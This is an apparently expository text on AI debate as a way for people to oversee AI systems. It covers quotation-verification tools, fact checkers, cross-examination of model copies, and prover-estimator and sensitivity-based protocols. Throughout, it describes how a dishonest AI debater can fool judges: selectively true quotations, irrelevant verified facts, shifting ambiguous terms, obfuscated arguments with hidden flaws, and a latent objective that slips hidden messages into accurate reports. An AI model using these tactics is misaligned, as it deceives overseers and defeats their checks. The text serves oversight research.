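Judges are right 54% of the time in lie-detection experiments and 84% or 88% of the time in debate experiments, and guessing gives 50% in both. The gap is not a measure of how much an opponent helps, because the judges do different tasks. In lie-detection experiments, they decide whether a stranger is sincere, usually with nothing to check. In a debate, they read evidence for two answers and can choose the right one without noticing anything dishonest about either speaker.

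Consultancy is closer to lie detection than debate is, because the judge hears only one speaker. Judges in the story experiments were right in 74% to 78% of consultancies with skilled advocates, so most of the gap between 54% and 88% existed without an opponent. Genuine quotations, longer sessions and carefully selected judges could all have contributed to that part of the gap. Adding an opponent raised accuracy by about ten points.

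The 54% figure is also more stable than accuracy in debates, which depends heavily on the questions and the debaters. Bond and DePaulo found that accuracy varied little across hundreds of groups of judges. Liu and colleagues' judges, most of whom read manipulated debates, were right only about 52% of the time. A developer can't assume that judges who reach 88% on debates about short stories will do as well on medical advice or computer code.

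## Quotations and facts the judge can check

The judges who reached 84% and 88% accuracy in debates about short stories had not read the stories, but they saw verified quotations, which are passages that software has confirmed come from the text. A dishonest advocate can't invent a verified quotation, so it serves the same purpose as the revealed pixel in Irving and Askell's picture game. Interview methods that count checkable details depend on somebody checking them, and here a program always does it.

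### How the quotation tool works

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, the tool works like this:

1. The debater, which can read the whole story, writes an argument and puts tags around any words it wants to quote.
2. Software strips the punctuation and capital letters from the quotation and the story, then searches the story for exactly the same run of words.
3. The software labels the quotation "verified" if it finds a match and "unverified" if it doesn't.
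4. The judge reads the argument with the labels in place, under instructions to trust only verified quotations. The opponent sees the labels too, and its own instructions encourage it to point out when the other side has quoted nothing.

The software does not check words in ordinary quotation marks. Kenton and colleagues reused the labels in their 2024 experiments and told their AI judges to treat such words as unverified.

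Michael and colleagues built a version for human debaters that highlighted genuine quotations in yellow. A panel beside the debate listed the quotations in the order they appeared in the story, which helped the judge see how they fitted together. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation. By the end of an average debate, the judge had seen 3.5% of the story. Without a limit on quotation, the debaters could have reproduced the whole story, and the judge would no longer have depended on them.

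The "verified" label proves only that the words occur in the story in that order. It doesn't show who says them, whether that character is lying, or whether the words are relevant to the question. Because the software ignores punctuation when it matches quotations, a debater could turn a character's question, "The gardener took the ring?", into a statement and still get the label. The debater could also quote only "the gardener took the ring" from a sentence that begins "It is not true that".

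### A true quotation that misleads

A liar doesn't need such tricks, because a complete and accurate sentence can mislead just as well. Suppose the story of the missing ring contains this passage, which the judge can't see:

"Mrs Hale saw the gardener carry the jewellery box out of her bedroom. She had asked him to mend the hinge, and the ring was inside when he brought it back."

The liar argues that the gardener is the thief and quotes the first sentence. The software verifies the quotation, and a judge who knew nothing else would reasonably suspect the gardener. The opponent then quotes the second sentence, which the software also verifies. The liar's quotation is still genuine, but it no longer supports the accusation. The liar can reply that the gardener might have come back for the ring later, but no passage in the story supports that.

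The opponent's reply worked because one short sentence was enough to reverse the impression. If the explanation had come forty pages later, or the author had only hinted at it, the opponent would have had more trouble finding it and showing why it mattered. In consultancy, nobody has a reason to supply the second sentence. The judge could ask what comes straight after each quotation, or a developer could make the tool print the neighbouring sentences automatically. That would expose quotations cut off at a convenient point, though it would also reveal more of the source, and it wouldn't bring up a contrary passage from another chapter.

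The debate experiments deliberately used questions that are hard to settle by quotation. Michael and colleagues left out questions that readers could answer from one or two sentences of the story. Khan and colleagues found that quotations could not easily demonstrate the right answer in 26% of the debates that their human judges got wrong.

Quoting more doesn't solve the problem either. Consultants in Michael and colleagues' study quoted an average of 402 characters per round, compared with 362 for two debaters together, yet judges were less accurate with consultants. The researchers suggest that consultants have to rely on quotations because the judge has no reason to trust their other claims. In a debate, even a claim with no supporting quotation becomes more credible if the opponent can't refute it.

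### What the tool contributes

The debate experiments never took the tool away from human judges, so nobody knows how much of their accuracy depends on it. The closest evidence from human judges is Parrish's first experiment. Excerpts from the story made judges slightly more accurate, and adding written arguments didn't help further.

Khan and colleagues isolated the quotation tool's effect with an AI judge, GPT-4-Turbo. They ran debates and consultancies in which the advocates could use only arguments, only quotations, or both. In both procedures, the judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone, because an advocate for the wrong answer could lie more easily in arguments. Letting advocates explain their quotations therefore helped the dishonest ones more than the honest ones, at least with this judge. The researchers kept the explanations in their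 main experiments because people find such debates more natural to read.

The labels help only if the judge pays attention to them. Khan and colleagues tested this by changing the labels in finished debates. Under their early instructions, the change made almost no difference to the AI judges' accuracy, which showed that the judges believed unverified quotations as readily as verified ones. Under stricter instructions, accuracy was high when the researchers marked the liar's quotations as unverified and low when they did the same to the honest debater's. The honest debater's quotations were still genuine, so a judge who relies on the labels can be misled when they are wrong.

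Human judges seem to value the quotations. Of the 16 who answered a survey partway through Khan's project, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations to decide. In the detective-story debates, judges who focused on physical evidence were right more often than the others.

Khan and colleagues say that their results apply only where debaters can give the judge verified evidence. Without it, a liar could make up a different version of the story, and the judge couldn't tell. Other subjects would need other tools, such as simulators for mathematics or experimental data for physics. A scientific question may depend on far more text than one short story, and a model may also use information from its training that it can't trace to a source.

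### When a few checks make the judge worse

The quotation tool checks wording. A more ambitious tool would let the judge check whether a claim is true, but in a 2026 experiment, a few such checks made AI judges less accurate.

The experimenter had an AI model write page-long descriptions of three fictional continents, then 106 questions about them. One question was whether a blockade had strengthened or weakened a country's economy compared with its rival's. Each question had a right answer and a plausible wrong one, and answering it meant combining several facts. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a model from 2024, read the description and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judge, which had not read the description, was either another copy of the same model or the much smaller Llama 3 8B.

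After reading the debate, the judge could submit a fixed number of factual claims to a checker, which was another copy of the larger model with access to the description. The checker could reply "yes" if the text supported the claim, "no" if the text contradicted it, or "not addressed". The table shows the share of debates that the dishonest debater won.

| Checks allowed | Larger judge | Smaller judge |
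|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |
| 20 | 0.0% | not tested |

Two checks raised the failure rate by 7.5 percentage points for both judges. The experimenter read the debates that a judge decided correctly without checks but incorrectly with them, and found two main causes.

One cause was wrong answers from the checker. In one case, the judge asked whether the text stated that a government had paid a penalty in iron "without dispute". The text said the government had paid but didn't mention whether anyone disputed it, so the checker should have replied "not addressed", but it replied "no". A reply like that makes an honest debater seem to be lying because of two unimportant words. Errors of this kind explained about 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes.

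The other cause, which explained about 80% of the smaller judge's new mistakes, was true claims that didn't matter. Suppose the dishonest debater mentions that the rival country still controlled the mountain passes, and the checker confirms it. That is little evidence of which economy gained from the blockade, but the judge gives the debater credit for being right. A verified quotation can mislead in the same way if the judge credits the debater because it is labeled as verified, without asking what it proves.

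The larger judge clearly gave the checks too much weight. Without them, it was right in 98% of debates, or odds of about 52 to 1. If it had been equally sure in every debate, it should have changed its verdict only when the checker's reply was more than 52 times as likely if the other answer was correct. A checker that sometimes makes mistakes because of a stray phrase can't provide evidence that strong.

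Each pair of figures for zero to five checks comes from 318 debates per judge, which aren't fully independent because there were three debates on every question. The figure for 20 checks comes from only 39 debates. A judge with a true failure rate of 1.9% would have a 47% chance of making no mistakes in 39 debates, so it isn't clear that 20 checks are better than none. The dishonest debaters were also weak, so the larger judge had little room to improve with checks. A person might notice that "without dispute" was beside the point, but no experiment has given human judges of debates the same kind of checker.

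### Checks as a deterrent

Checking can also discourage advocates from inventing facts. The experiment on fictional continents couldn't show this effect, because the debaters had no training from which they could learn that invented facts might be caught.

Suppose an argument contains 20 claims, two of them invented. The judge checks a few at random, and an advocate loses automatically if the judge finds an invented one. The chance that every check misses both is

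3 checks: (18/20) × (17/19) × (16/18) ≈ 0.72

4 checks: (18/20) × (17/19) × (16/18) × (15/17) ≈ 0.63

Suppose also that the inventions raise the liar's chance of winning from 40% to 60% if the judge doesn't find them. With three checks, inventing facts still helps the liar, which wins 0.72 × 60% = 43% of the time. With four checks, it wins only 38% of the time, less than the 40% it would win by sticking to the truth. If the liar has an opponent, the judge can limit the checks to the claims the opponent disputes, which takes much less work.

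But the automatic penalty needs a reliable checker. If the checker wrongly rejects one true claim in 20, an advocate who says nothing false still has a 19% chance of losing when the judge makes four checks (1 − 0.95⁴). Software that compares wording is far less likely to make this mistake than a model that interprets a text.

Honest advocates also make mistakes, so Michael and colleagues didn't tell their judges to punish every false statement as heavily as possible. The judges still usually ruled against a debater caught in an obvious lie. In 8% of the debates the judges got wrong, the honest debater had been caught saying something false.

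### Accurate statements with a second purpose

Even a perfect checker would leave advocates free to choose which true things to say. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, argue that an AI system could use this freedom to influence the judge on a question that nobody is debating. In a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe, for example, a debater can prove that it is by choosing evidence that also suggests neglected maintenance caused the damage. The verdict is right and each statement is accurate, but the judge has also formed a view about who is to blame.

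Holland and colleagues describe such a system as having two objectives. The task objective, Φ, is to win the debate. The latent objective, Ψ, is some other effect on what the judge learns. The system tries to maximise

U = Φ + λΨ

where λ is how much it cares about the second objective. It considers only strategies that keep its chance of winning above a set level. If many different arguments would win, it can pick the one that serves Ψ best.

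They prove their main result for a mathematical form of debate about a long calculation that involves chance. At each of T steps, one debater reports the probability that the next result will be a 1 instead of a 0, and that report sets the odds for the step. The opponent makes its own estimate and can stop the debate to challenge a report that is too far off, which the judge then tests. All of them estimate by sampling, so the rules have to tolerate small errors. The debater can hide a message in that tolerance. If Q is a fact unrelated to the verdict, written as +1 or −1, the debater reports

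reported probability = honest estimate + ΔQ

where Δ is a small bias. Holland and colleagues show that if Δ is below 1/(16d), the debater's chance of winning stays within about 1.4 percentage points of the chance that the calculation itself gives a "yes". Here d is a number that is larger for calculations that are more sensitive to error. Meanwhile, the amount that the judge's record of the debate reveals about Q is at least

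a constant × h × min(1, Δ²T)

where h is how uncertain Q was at the start. Until it reaches its ceiling, this minimum doubles when the number of steps doubles and quadruples when the bias doubles. Rules that guarantee accurate reports and a correct verdict therefore don't prevent a debater from conveying something else as well.

The numbers in the proof are far from those in any debate a person would read. The smallest possible d is 150, which limits the bias to 1/2,400. A debater with an honest estimate of 60% could report 60.04%. With that bias, Δ²T reaches 1 only after 2,400², or about 5.8 million, steps. An advocate who chooses between true facts about a bridge can slant its case much more than that, so the general argument may matter more for human judges than the theorem.

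The theorem also measures what the record reveals, which may differ from what a judge believes. It involves no wrong verdicts, and the hidden message could even be true. The danger is that human judges may form an opinion about blame that nobody has tested. The opponent could object, but it has little reason to use words on a point that won't affect who wins.

Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent challenge the average of the last W reports as well as single ones. Random errors tend to cancel out in an average but a consistent bias doesn't, so the judge can detect a bias as small as 1/(d√W). In their proof, a debater with at least that much bias wins at most one debate in 150, while an unbiased debater with a true claim wins at least three in five. This method takes more work from the judge, who would need a window of 256 steps to catch a bias of 1/(16d). A human judge could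 more simply treat only the debated question as settled and hold a separate debate about the maintenance if it matters.

### Whether people look at the sources

Software can automatically check quotations against their source, but a person has to decide to check many other facts, and most people seldom do.

Liao and Sundar's experiment in *Chat but Verify*, which found that people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, also tested ways to encourage checking. The researchers told 477 people they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person chose a question from a list and received a false answer, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. The researchers varied how conversational the chatbot was and whether people saw no verification feature, a small icon warning that the answer might be wrong, an optional verification button, or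 a verification button they had to click before continuing.

McVerry reports that nearly half of the people who could choose whether to verify the answer did so. Trust fell only among people who clicked a button, and the warning icon alone didn't lower it. Developers therefore shouldn't expect a line such as "AI can make mistakes" on every answer to protect judges.

The chatbot was wrong every time, so the experiment can't show whether verification improved people's judgement or only made them more suspicious. People who chose to click may also have been more doubtful to begin with, although the compulsory button avoids that problem.

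People check much less when nothing prompts them. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, studied the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI-written summary with links to its sources. People clicked one of those links on about 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary. They were also more likely to stop browsing when there was a summary (26%) than when there wasn't (16%). The researchers counted only the first three sources in each summary, and many searches are too trivial to be worth checking, so 1% is a poor estimate of how often a careful judge would check.

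Asking people to assess accuracy seems to help, but not by much. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge answers from nine AI systems. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, but the students clicked them only about 12% of the time. They were still mostly satisfied with the answers. Twelve students are too few to estimate a precise rate, but a larger experiment found similar behaviour.

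In that experiment, reported in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated how much they trusted the answers. Some saw no citations, and others saw one or five. People checked the citations for 193 of 1,976 answers, or just under 10%, although they only had to move the mouse over a number to see the web address. About 42% of those who saw citations checked at least once.

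For some participants, the researchers replaced the citations with addresses taken from other people's questions. People trusted answers with these irrelevant citations less than answers with relevant ones, but more than answers with none. They trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. The smaller AI judge made a similar mistake when it credited a debater for a confirmed but irrelevant fact. A dishonest advocate could therefore benefit just by displaying a citation, if neither the judge nor an opponent looks it up.

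Ding and colleagues also found that people who checked the answers trusted them less. This may be because doubt led them to check, rather than because checking made them doubtful. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) offer some support for that reading in *The Decision to Verify*. They gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was right on three and wrong on three. People could look up anything they liked, and a browser extension recorded the sites they visited. Some people always checked and others never did. The decision depended mainly on what they already thought of chatbots and much less on the particular answer, so people did not check only the answers that needed checking.

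Consulting another AI system was associated with higher accuracy in this experiment, but searching the web wasn't. That is encouraging for debate, which includes a second system by design. It is weaker support for asking another copy of the same model to check an advocate, because the copy may make the same mistakes.

None of these people were judging a debate, and paid judges with a verdict to give would probably check more often. A developer still shouldn't rely on them to open links. It would be safer to have software check each citation and show the result beside the claim, along with the passage that is supposed to support it. The judge could then focus on whether the passage supports the claim, and an opponent could quote the next sentence if it changes the passage's meaning.

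## Cross-examination and consistency checks

A judge who has no source to check can still compare an advocate's statements with one another. Lawyers do this when they confront a witness with an earlier statement. *Detecting Deception within Small Groups* reports that both professionals and the public take inconsistency as a sign of lying. In people, inconsistency is a poor sign of lying unless the interviewer makes it hard for liars to stay consistent. Making it hard should be easier with an AI advocate, because a developer can copy it and question the copies separately.

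### Why honest people are inconsistent

The psychologists Pär Anders Granhag and Leif Strömwall proposed that liars know contradictions look suspicious, so they memorise what they have said and repeat it. Honest people try to recall the event each time, and because memory is partly a reconstruction, some details change between tellings.

In an experiment by Granhag and Strömwall (2002), people watched a staged violent incident and answered questions about it three times over 11 days. Half told the truth and half lied to protect the attackers. The researchers found no direct contradictions in the true or false statements they analysed. Liars and honest people also repeated and omitted similar proportions of details, although liars added more new ones. *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception* (Masip, Blandón-Gitlin and colleagues, 2016) reports that in earlier experiments of this kind,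 liars were at least as consistent as honest people.

Contradictions between a witness's accounts are stronger evidence of error than added or dropped details. *The effect of credibility assessment techniques on consistency and subsequent memory* describes an experiment by Gilbert and Fisher in which people recalled the same event twice, with different prompts. Details that people gave both times were 95% accurate, those they gave only the first time were 93% accurate, and those they added the second time were 87% accurate. A judge who distrusted a witness for adding or dropping a detail would therefore usually be wrong. Contradictory details were rare and only 49% accurate, about what one would expect if one of two incompatible versions is usually right.

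### Making liars improvise

Liars do worse when they can't prepare. In two experiments by the psychologist Jeffrey Walczyk and colleagues, people answered questions about their lives and recent activities. Honest people had seven to ten times higher odds of answering consistently within a session than unrehearsed liars, and rehearsal helped liars only a little.

Masip and colleagues designed an interview to defeat the strategy of repeating a story. Guilty participants committed a mock crime, while innocent ones carried out harmless tasks. Everyone had to convince an interviewer that they had done the harmless tasks. Before the interview, the guilty could ask the experimenter for as much information about those tasks as they wanted. The interviewer asked about specific details, such as the colour of an office door, and told people to answer quickly. A week later, without warning, the participants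 had to answer the same questions again.

This time, liars changed their answers more often than honest people did. A formula based on consistency classified about 70% of participants correctly, and one that also included evasive answers, such as "I don't remember", classified over 90% correctly. These rates are probably too high, as they are for other formulas fitted to known lies. The interviewers were right only 54% of the time, so they made little use of the evidence in the answers. Software that compares two transcripts line by line might do better than they did.

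The experiment doesn't show whether the surprise, the delay, the minor details or the time pressure exposed the liars. None of these would necessarily work on an AI advocate, which can consult the whole source and its own earlier answers. Deeb also found in *(In)Consistencies as Cues to Deception* that familiarity with an event seems to help both liars and honest people give consistent statements. To make an AI advocate improvise, the questioner has to remove its record of its earlier answers.

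### Questioning a copy

A developer can do this by returning the advocate to an earlier point in the debate. With a language model, supplying only the transcript up to that point can be enough. The restored copy has no information about what the advocate said later or why the question matters, so it can't adjust its answer to fit.

The method resembles questioning two suspects in separate rooms, except that here both are copies of the same model. The copies may give the same false answer without coordinating, because it is the most obvious one. They will contradict each other only if the later debate affects the answer or if the model's answers vary by chance.

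Suppose a dishonest advocate has used a vague term without settling what it means. Each copy explains the term one way 70% of the time and another way 30% of the time. The chance that five copies all agree is

0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.17

so the five answers will contain a contradiction 83% of the time. Now suppose an honest advocate had one meaning in mind, but each copy has a 5% chance of explaining it badly. Its five copies will contradict each other 23% of the time. A contradiction is therefore less than four times as likely to come from the dishonest advocate, so the judge shouldn't treat it as proof of dishonesty. An opponent could also provoke contradictions by asking something so obscure that honest copies answer it differently.

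### The trick that cross-examination was meant to stop

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described cross-examination as a remedy for a trick they had seen in debates between people. The dishonest debater makes an ambiguous statement and later gives it whichever meaning is convenient.

In one of the researchers' examples, a dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). It says that three lie between 0 and 5 and two lie between 5 and 10. If the opponent disputes the first claim, the debater lists 2, 3 and 5. If the opponent disputes the second, it lists 5 and 7. Each list is right if "between" includes the endpoints, but the debater has counted 5 twice.

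An opponent could explain the trick in one sentence here, but it was harder to explain in a physics debate about an iceberg containing an air bubble, where "the iceberg" could mean the ice alone or both the ice and the air. The debaters had little space, and the judge had to follow how the meaning changed from one step to the next.

With AI debaters, cross-examination would work like this:

1. Software saves a copy of a debater whenever it makes a statement.
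2. The opponent later asks the copy what the statement meant, for example whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5. The copy doesn't know which part of the argument the opponent plans to attack.
3. The opponent uses the answer to choose a target. If the second range excludes 5, it contains only one prime. If both ranges include 5, they overlap and the debater can't add the two counts.
4. If the debater later gives a different meaning, the opponent quotes the copy's answer to the judge.

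The debater can refuse to answer clearly, but the opponent can then quote the refusal. In complexity theory, cross-examination extends the class of problems debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions are far too long for the judge to read. That result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power.

Human debaters can't be copied, so Barnes and Christiano devised two substitutes for questioning a saved copy. A debater surprised by an opponent's answer could return to an earlier point and replay the debate from there, which required good faith from both sides. Alternatively, a teammate who had seen only the early part of the debate could answer for the debater being questioned.

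The researchers found cross-examination promising, but their evidence was informal. They were revising their rules as they discovered problems, and did not compare judges' accuracy with and without it. They also worried that cross-examination might make training unstable, because a debater would gain by being unpredictable to its opponent while still agreeing with its own copies.

In its research agenda, AISI points out that more recent human experiments, such as the one by Michael and colleagues, haven't used cross-examination, and asks whether anyone can replicate its benefit. Judges in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues could question either debater between turns. This tests consistency less strongly than cross-examination does, because the debater can fit its answer to what both sides have already said.

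AISI warns that human debaters can't fully reproduce the questioning of saved copies. But researchers can save copies of the debaters if they are AI systems and only the judges are human, as in Rahman's experiment. They could let debaters question these copies in half the debates, then compare the judges' accuracy with and without questioning. The debaters would need to be good enough to exploit ambiguity, since otherwise there would be nothing for cross-examination to correct.

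### Automated checks and their logical limit

Software can also look for contradictions without an opponent. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, asked AI systems related questions whose answers had to obey a simple rule. A chess program gave opposite assessments of equivalent positions. GPT-4 forecast that sports records would sometimes get worse over time, which is impossible. A model deciding on bail released a defendant only after the researchers had added a serious crime to his or her record. The researchers could find these errors without knowing the best chess move, the future record or the right bail decision.

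*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2025) measures contradictions between a model's forecasts by how much money a gambler could make from them. Suppose a model gives each of two rival candidates a 60% chance of winning an election. A gambler sells the model a ticket on each candidate for 60p, and each ticket pays £1 if that candidate wins. The gambler collects £1.20 and pays out at most £1, so he makes at least 20p whatever the result. More consistent models also tended to forecast more accurately, so these checks can help compare forecasters before anyone knows the outcomes.

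A contradiction proves that at least one statement is false, but not which one or whether the speaker lied. Consistency proves even less. A model that gives one candidate a 90% chance of winning and the other 10% is consistent, since the chances add up to 100%, but it may have chosen the wrong favourite. A model with a firm misconception will also give the same wrong answer every time.

Training could make consistency less informative. If advocates lose whenever they contradict themselves, training should favor consistent lies. Cross-examination should therefore be most useful when someone can check the answers against evidence, as interviewers do with human suspects in the strategic use of evidence.

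### A flaw that nobody can find

Cross-examination makes a debater say exactly what it means, but the opponent still has to find the false claim. Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often prevent this with an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument with a flaw that neither the opponent nor the judge can locate with reasonable effort.

Take an argument of 1,000 steps that is sound only if every step is true. One step is false, and the judge has time to inspect ten. If the opponent knows where the flaw is, one inspection is enough. If nobody knows, the judge has to choose steps at random and will find the flaw with probability

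10 / 1,000 = 1%

Finding ten true steps barely raises a judge's confidence that the argument is sound. If the judge began undecided between a sound argument and one with a single false step, their confidence would rise from 50% to 1 / (1 + 0.99) ≈ 50.3%.

A liar can build such an argument without knowing where its flaw is. Barnes and Christiano give a recipe in formal logic, which also works for the missing ring. The niece took it, but a debater has to show that the gardener did. Suppose neither debater knows who went upstairs after lunch. The liar makes two claims:

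- Nobody but the gardener went upstairs after lunch.
- If nobody but the gardener went upstairs after lunch, the gardener took the ring.

If somebody else did go upstairs, the first claim is false and logicians count the second as true. If nobody else did, the first claim is true but the second is false, because the niece must have taken the ring before lunch. Either way, exactly one claim is false, and neither debater can tell which. The liar can then support each claim with two more, using another fact that neither debater knows. Each round doubles the number of claims but leaves only one false, so after ten rounds just one of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 claims is false.

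The opponent may be certain that the conclusion is wrong and still be unable to identify the false claim behind it. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test proves that the number has factors without revealing them. A liar claims that there are no factors below some value X and none above it. The opponent knows that one of these claims is false, but finding out which would mean making progress on factoring the number, which is impractical with known methods.

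Barnes and Christiano doubted that this example would fool a judge in practice, because a judge could learn that the test is much easier to verify than the search for factors. They were more worried about their physics debates, where they concluded that a liar could construct an obfuscated argument for every question they were studying. They saw no reliable way to tell those arguments from honest ones.

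An honest debater may also need a long argument, and a liar can object that it must contain a mistake somewhere. Whether the argument is honest or dishonest, the judge sees an opponent who can't say what is wrong with it. Accepting such arguments lets liars win by obfuscation, but rejecting them makes honest debaters lose whenever the truth takes a long argument to establish. In some of the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out, a judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to favour the honest side, a requirement they thought was probably unreasonable.

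A detector that reads a lying model's internal activity might reveal that the model doesn't believe its conclusion, but it couldn't locate a flaw that the model hasn't located.

Some long arguments are much easier to check because a single error can't overturn them. The table shows how the chance of finding an error changes when more of the 1,000 steps are false.

| False steps | Chance that ten random inspections find one |
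|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 65% |
| 250 | 94% |

If an argument's conclusion could be wrong only when at least 250 steps were false, inspecting ten steps would usually be enough to find a false one. Two recent versions of debate rely on this.

### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the opponent an easier job. One system, the prover, defends an answer. The other, the estimator, only has to say how likely each claim is to be true:

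1. The prover gives an answer, and the estimator states its own probability for the claim in question.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the claim into a few smaller ones.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims.
4. If these imply a different probability for the larger claim, the prover gains points for having called the direction correctly and loses points for having called it wrongly.
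5. The prover chooses one of the smaller claims, and they repeat steps 2 to 4 with it.
6. When the claim is small enough, a person judges it.

Apart from a multiplier that makes later rounds worth more, the prover's score in the last round is

a × (verdict − estimate)

The verdict is 1 for true and 0 for false. The value of a is +1 if the prover called the estimate too low, −1 if too high, and 0 if about right. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains.

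The 1,000-step argument shows why obfuscation stops paying. For simplicity, let the estimator assess all the steps at once. It knows only that one of them is false, so it rejects the conclusion and gives each step a 99.9% chance of being true. The liar picks a step and says that 99.9% is too low. It gains 0.001 if the step is true and loses 0.999 if the step is false, so its average score is

0.999 × 0.001 − 0.001 × 0.999 = 0

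The dishonest prover can't exploit a flaw it is unable to find. An honest prover with a sound argument would gain 0.001 every time, because every step is true and the estimator's doubts are mistaken. But that difference is too small to be much use in training.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require a stable argument, one that small errors can't overturn. If the chance of error in each smaller claim is at most ε, the chance that the errors change the conclusion must be at most ρε, for some modest number ρ. Their example is the claim that most studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do. About a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to change the conclusion, so ρ is 4. If an argument has 1,000 steps and all of them must be correct, ρ is 1,000.

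The protocol guarantees that a prover with a stable argument, who can correctly answer every claim in it, will get at least a minimum average score by being honest, whatever the estimator does. It also guarantees that for any dishonest prover, even one with an unstable argument, some estimator can keep the average score low while using only moderately more computing power than the prover.

The protocol therefore errs towards rejection. It is designed not to reward an obfuscated lie, but it also fails to reward a true conclusion if every argument the prover can find for it is unstable. Mathematical proofs often depend on every step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving claims that need such proofs to proof-checking software and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of imperfect evidence.

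The guarantee against lying holds only on average over many questions, so the protocol can still reward a wrong answer to a particular one. The estimator's best strategy also depends on the prover's, which could make training harder. An early version of the paper had an error in its main theorem because of how it defined stability. The July 2026 version corrects the error.

### Checking a claim at random

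*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) uses stability more directly. Alice breaks her answer into smaller claims and says which of them are true. If Bob shows that a small enough number of errors in these claims would overturn her answer, she loses at once. Otherwise he picks one claim at random, and Alice breaks it down the same way. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the claim that remains, and Alice wins if she was right about it.

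Suppose Alice says that most of the 99 papers on a subject support her answer, and that 66 of them do. If most of the papers do not, then at most 49 support it and Alice has described at least 17 papers wrongly. When Bob picks one of her 66 at random, his chance of choosing a false claim is at least

17 / 66 ≈ 26%

or about one in four. With ten independent picks, he would find a false claim about 95% of the time, compared with 1% for the 1,000-step argument. If Alice had claimed the support of only 50 papers, one mistake would have been enough to destroy her majority. Bob could then object that her answer was too sensitive, and Alice would lose even if she was right.

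Bob doesn't need to know which papers Alice has described wrongly, or even understand the subject. He needs only to work out how her conclusion depends on the smaller claims, and a standard calculation tells him how often to pick each one. If the argument's sensitivity is ρ, his chance of picking a false claim is at least 1/ρ in every round. Over d rounds, his chance of leading the human judge to a false claim is at least

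1 / ρᵈ

With a sensitivity of 4 and three rounds, one cross-examination would have at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a liar. Repeating it about 150 times would catch a liar at least 90% of the time, and each repetition would need one human judgement. If each claim rested on 99 others, checking everything would take 99³ judgements, or nearly a million.

These guarantees are stronger than those of prover-estimator debate because they hold for each question instead of on average, and because honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol that treats people only as a source of answers can work with substantially fewer judgements. But the new protocol accepts the same kind of argument as the old one, so it doesn't help an honest debater who needs all 1,000 steps.

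### When people misjudge the last claim

Both proofs define a person's verdict on a small claim as correct. Stability limits the damage from mistakes in the smaller claims, but neither theorem allows for a mistaken verdict at the end, although people make mistakes and even a few would matter.

Suppose a judge is wrong about 5% of small claims, at random. In the three-round example, an honest Alice would lose 5% of her debates. A liar whom Bob exposed at the minimum rate would lose

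(1/64) × 0.95 + (63/64) × 0.05 ≈ 6.4%

If one loss counted as proof of lying, an honest Alice would almost certainly fail at some point in 150 debates. Developers would have to compare loss rates instead, and reliably telling 5% from 6.4% would take thousands of debates. Repetition wouldn't help with a claim that most people misjudge in the same way, and a dishonest debater could steer towards such claims if it could predict them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error as a problem for future protocols to address.

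Li and colleagues offer proofs but no experiments, and AISI's agenda describes prover-estimator debate as untested. AISI proposes trying it with human participants and measuring how much small changes to a debate affect its outcome. Such an experiment should also record how often people misjudge the small claims left at the end, because both proofs assume that people never misjudge them.

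## Using several judges

A developer who doubts one person's verdict can ask several people and go with the majority. This protects against mistakes that judges make separately, such as a lapse of attention, but not against mistakes that most people make, which are the ones a dishonest advocate would look for.

### The jury theorem

The mathematical case for a panel comes from the eighteenth-century French thinker Nicolas de Condorcet. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) give its modern form in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*. If the judges are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority verdict becomes almost certain to be right as the panel grows. "Independent" means that one judge's mistake doesn't make another's more likely.

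Suppose that each judge is right 54% of the time, the average in lie-detection experiments. A majority of three is right if all three judges are right or exactly two are:

0.54³ + 3 × 0.54² × 0.46 ≈ 0.56

Among 101 such judges, the number who are right averages 54.5, with a standard deviation of √(101 × 0.54 × 0.46) ≈ 5.0. A majority needs at least 51. Measuring from halfway between 50 and 51, its chance of being right is

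Φ((54.5 − 50.5) / 5.0) = Φ(0.8) ≈ 0.79

The table compares this with two other accuracy rates. People judging the detective-story debates were right 41% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke second, and people judging human debaters who argued about a hidden story were right 84% of the time.

| Independent judges | Each right 41% of the time | Each right 54% of the time | Each right 84% of the time |
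|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 41% | 54% | 84% |
| 3 | 37% | 56% | 93% |
| 11 | 27% | 61% | nearly 100% |
| 101 | 3% | 79% | nearly 100% |

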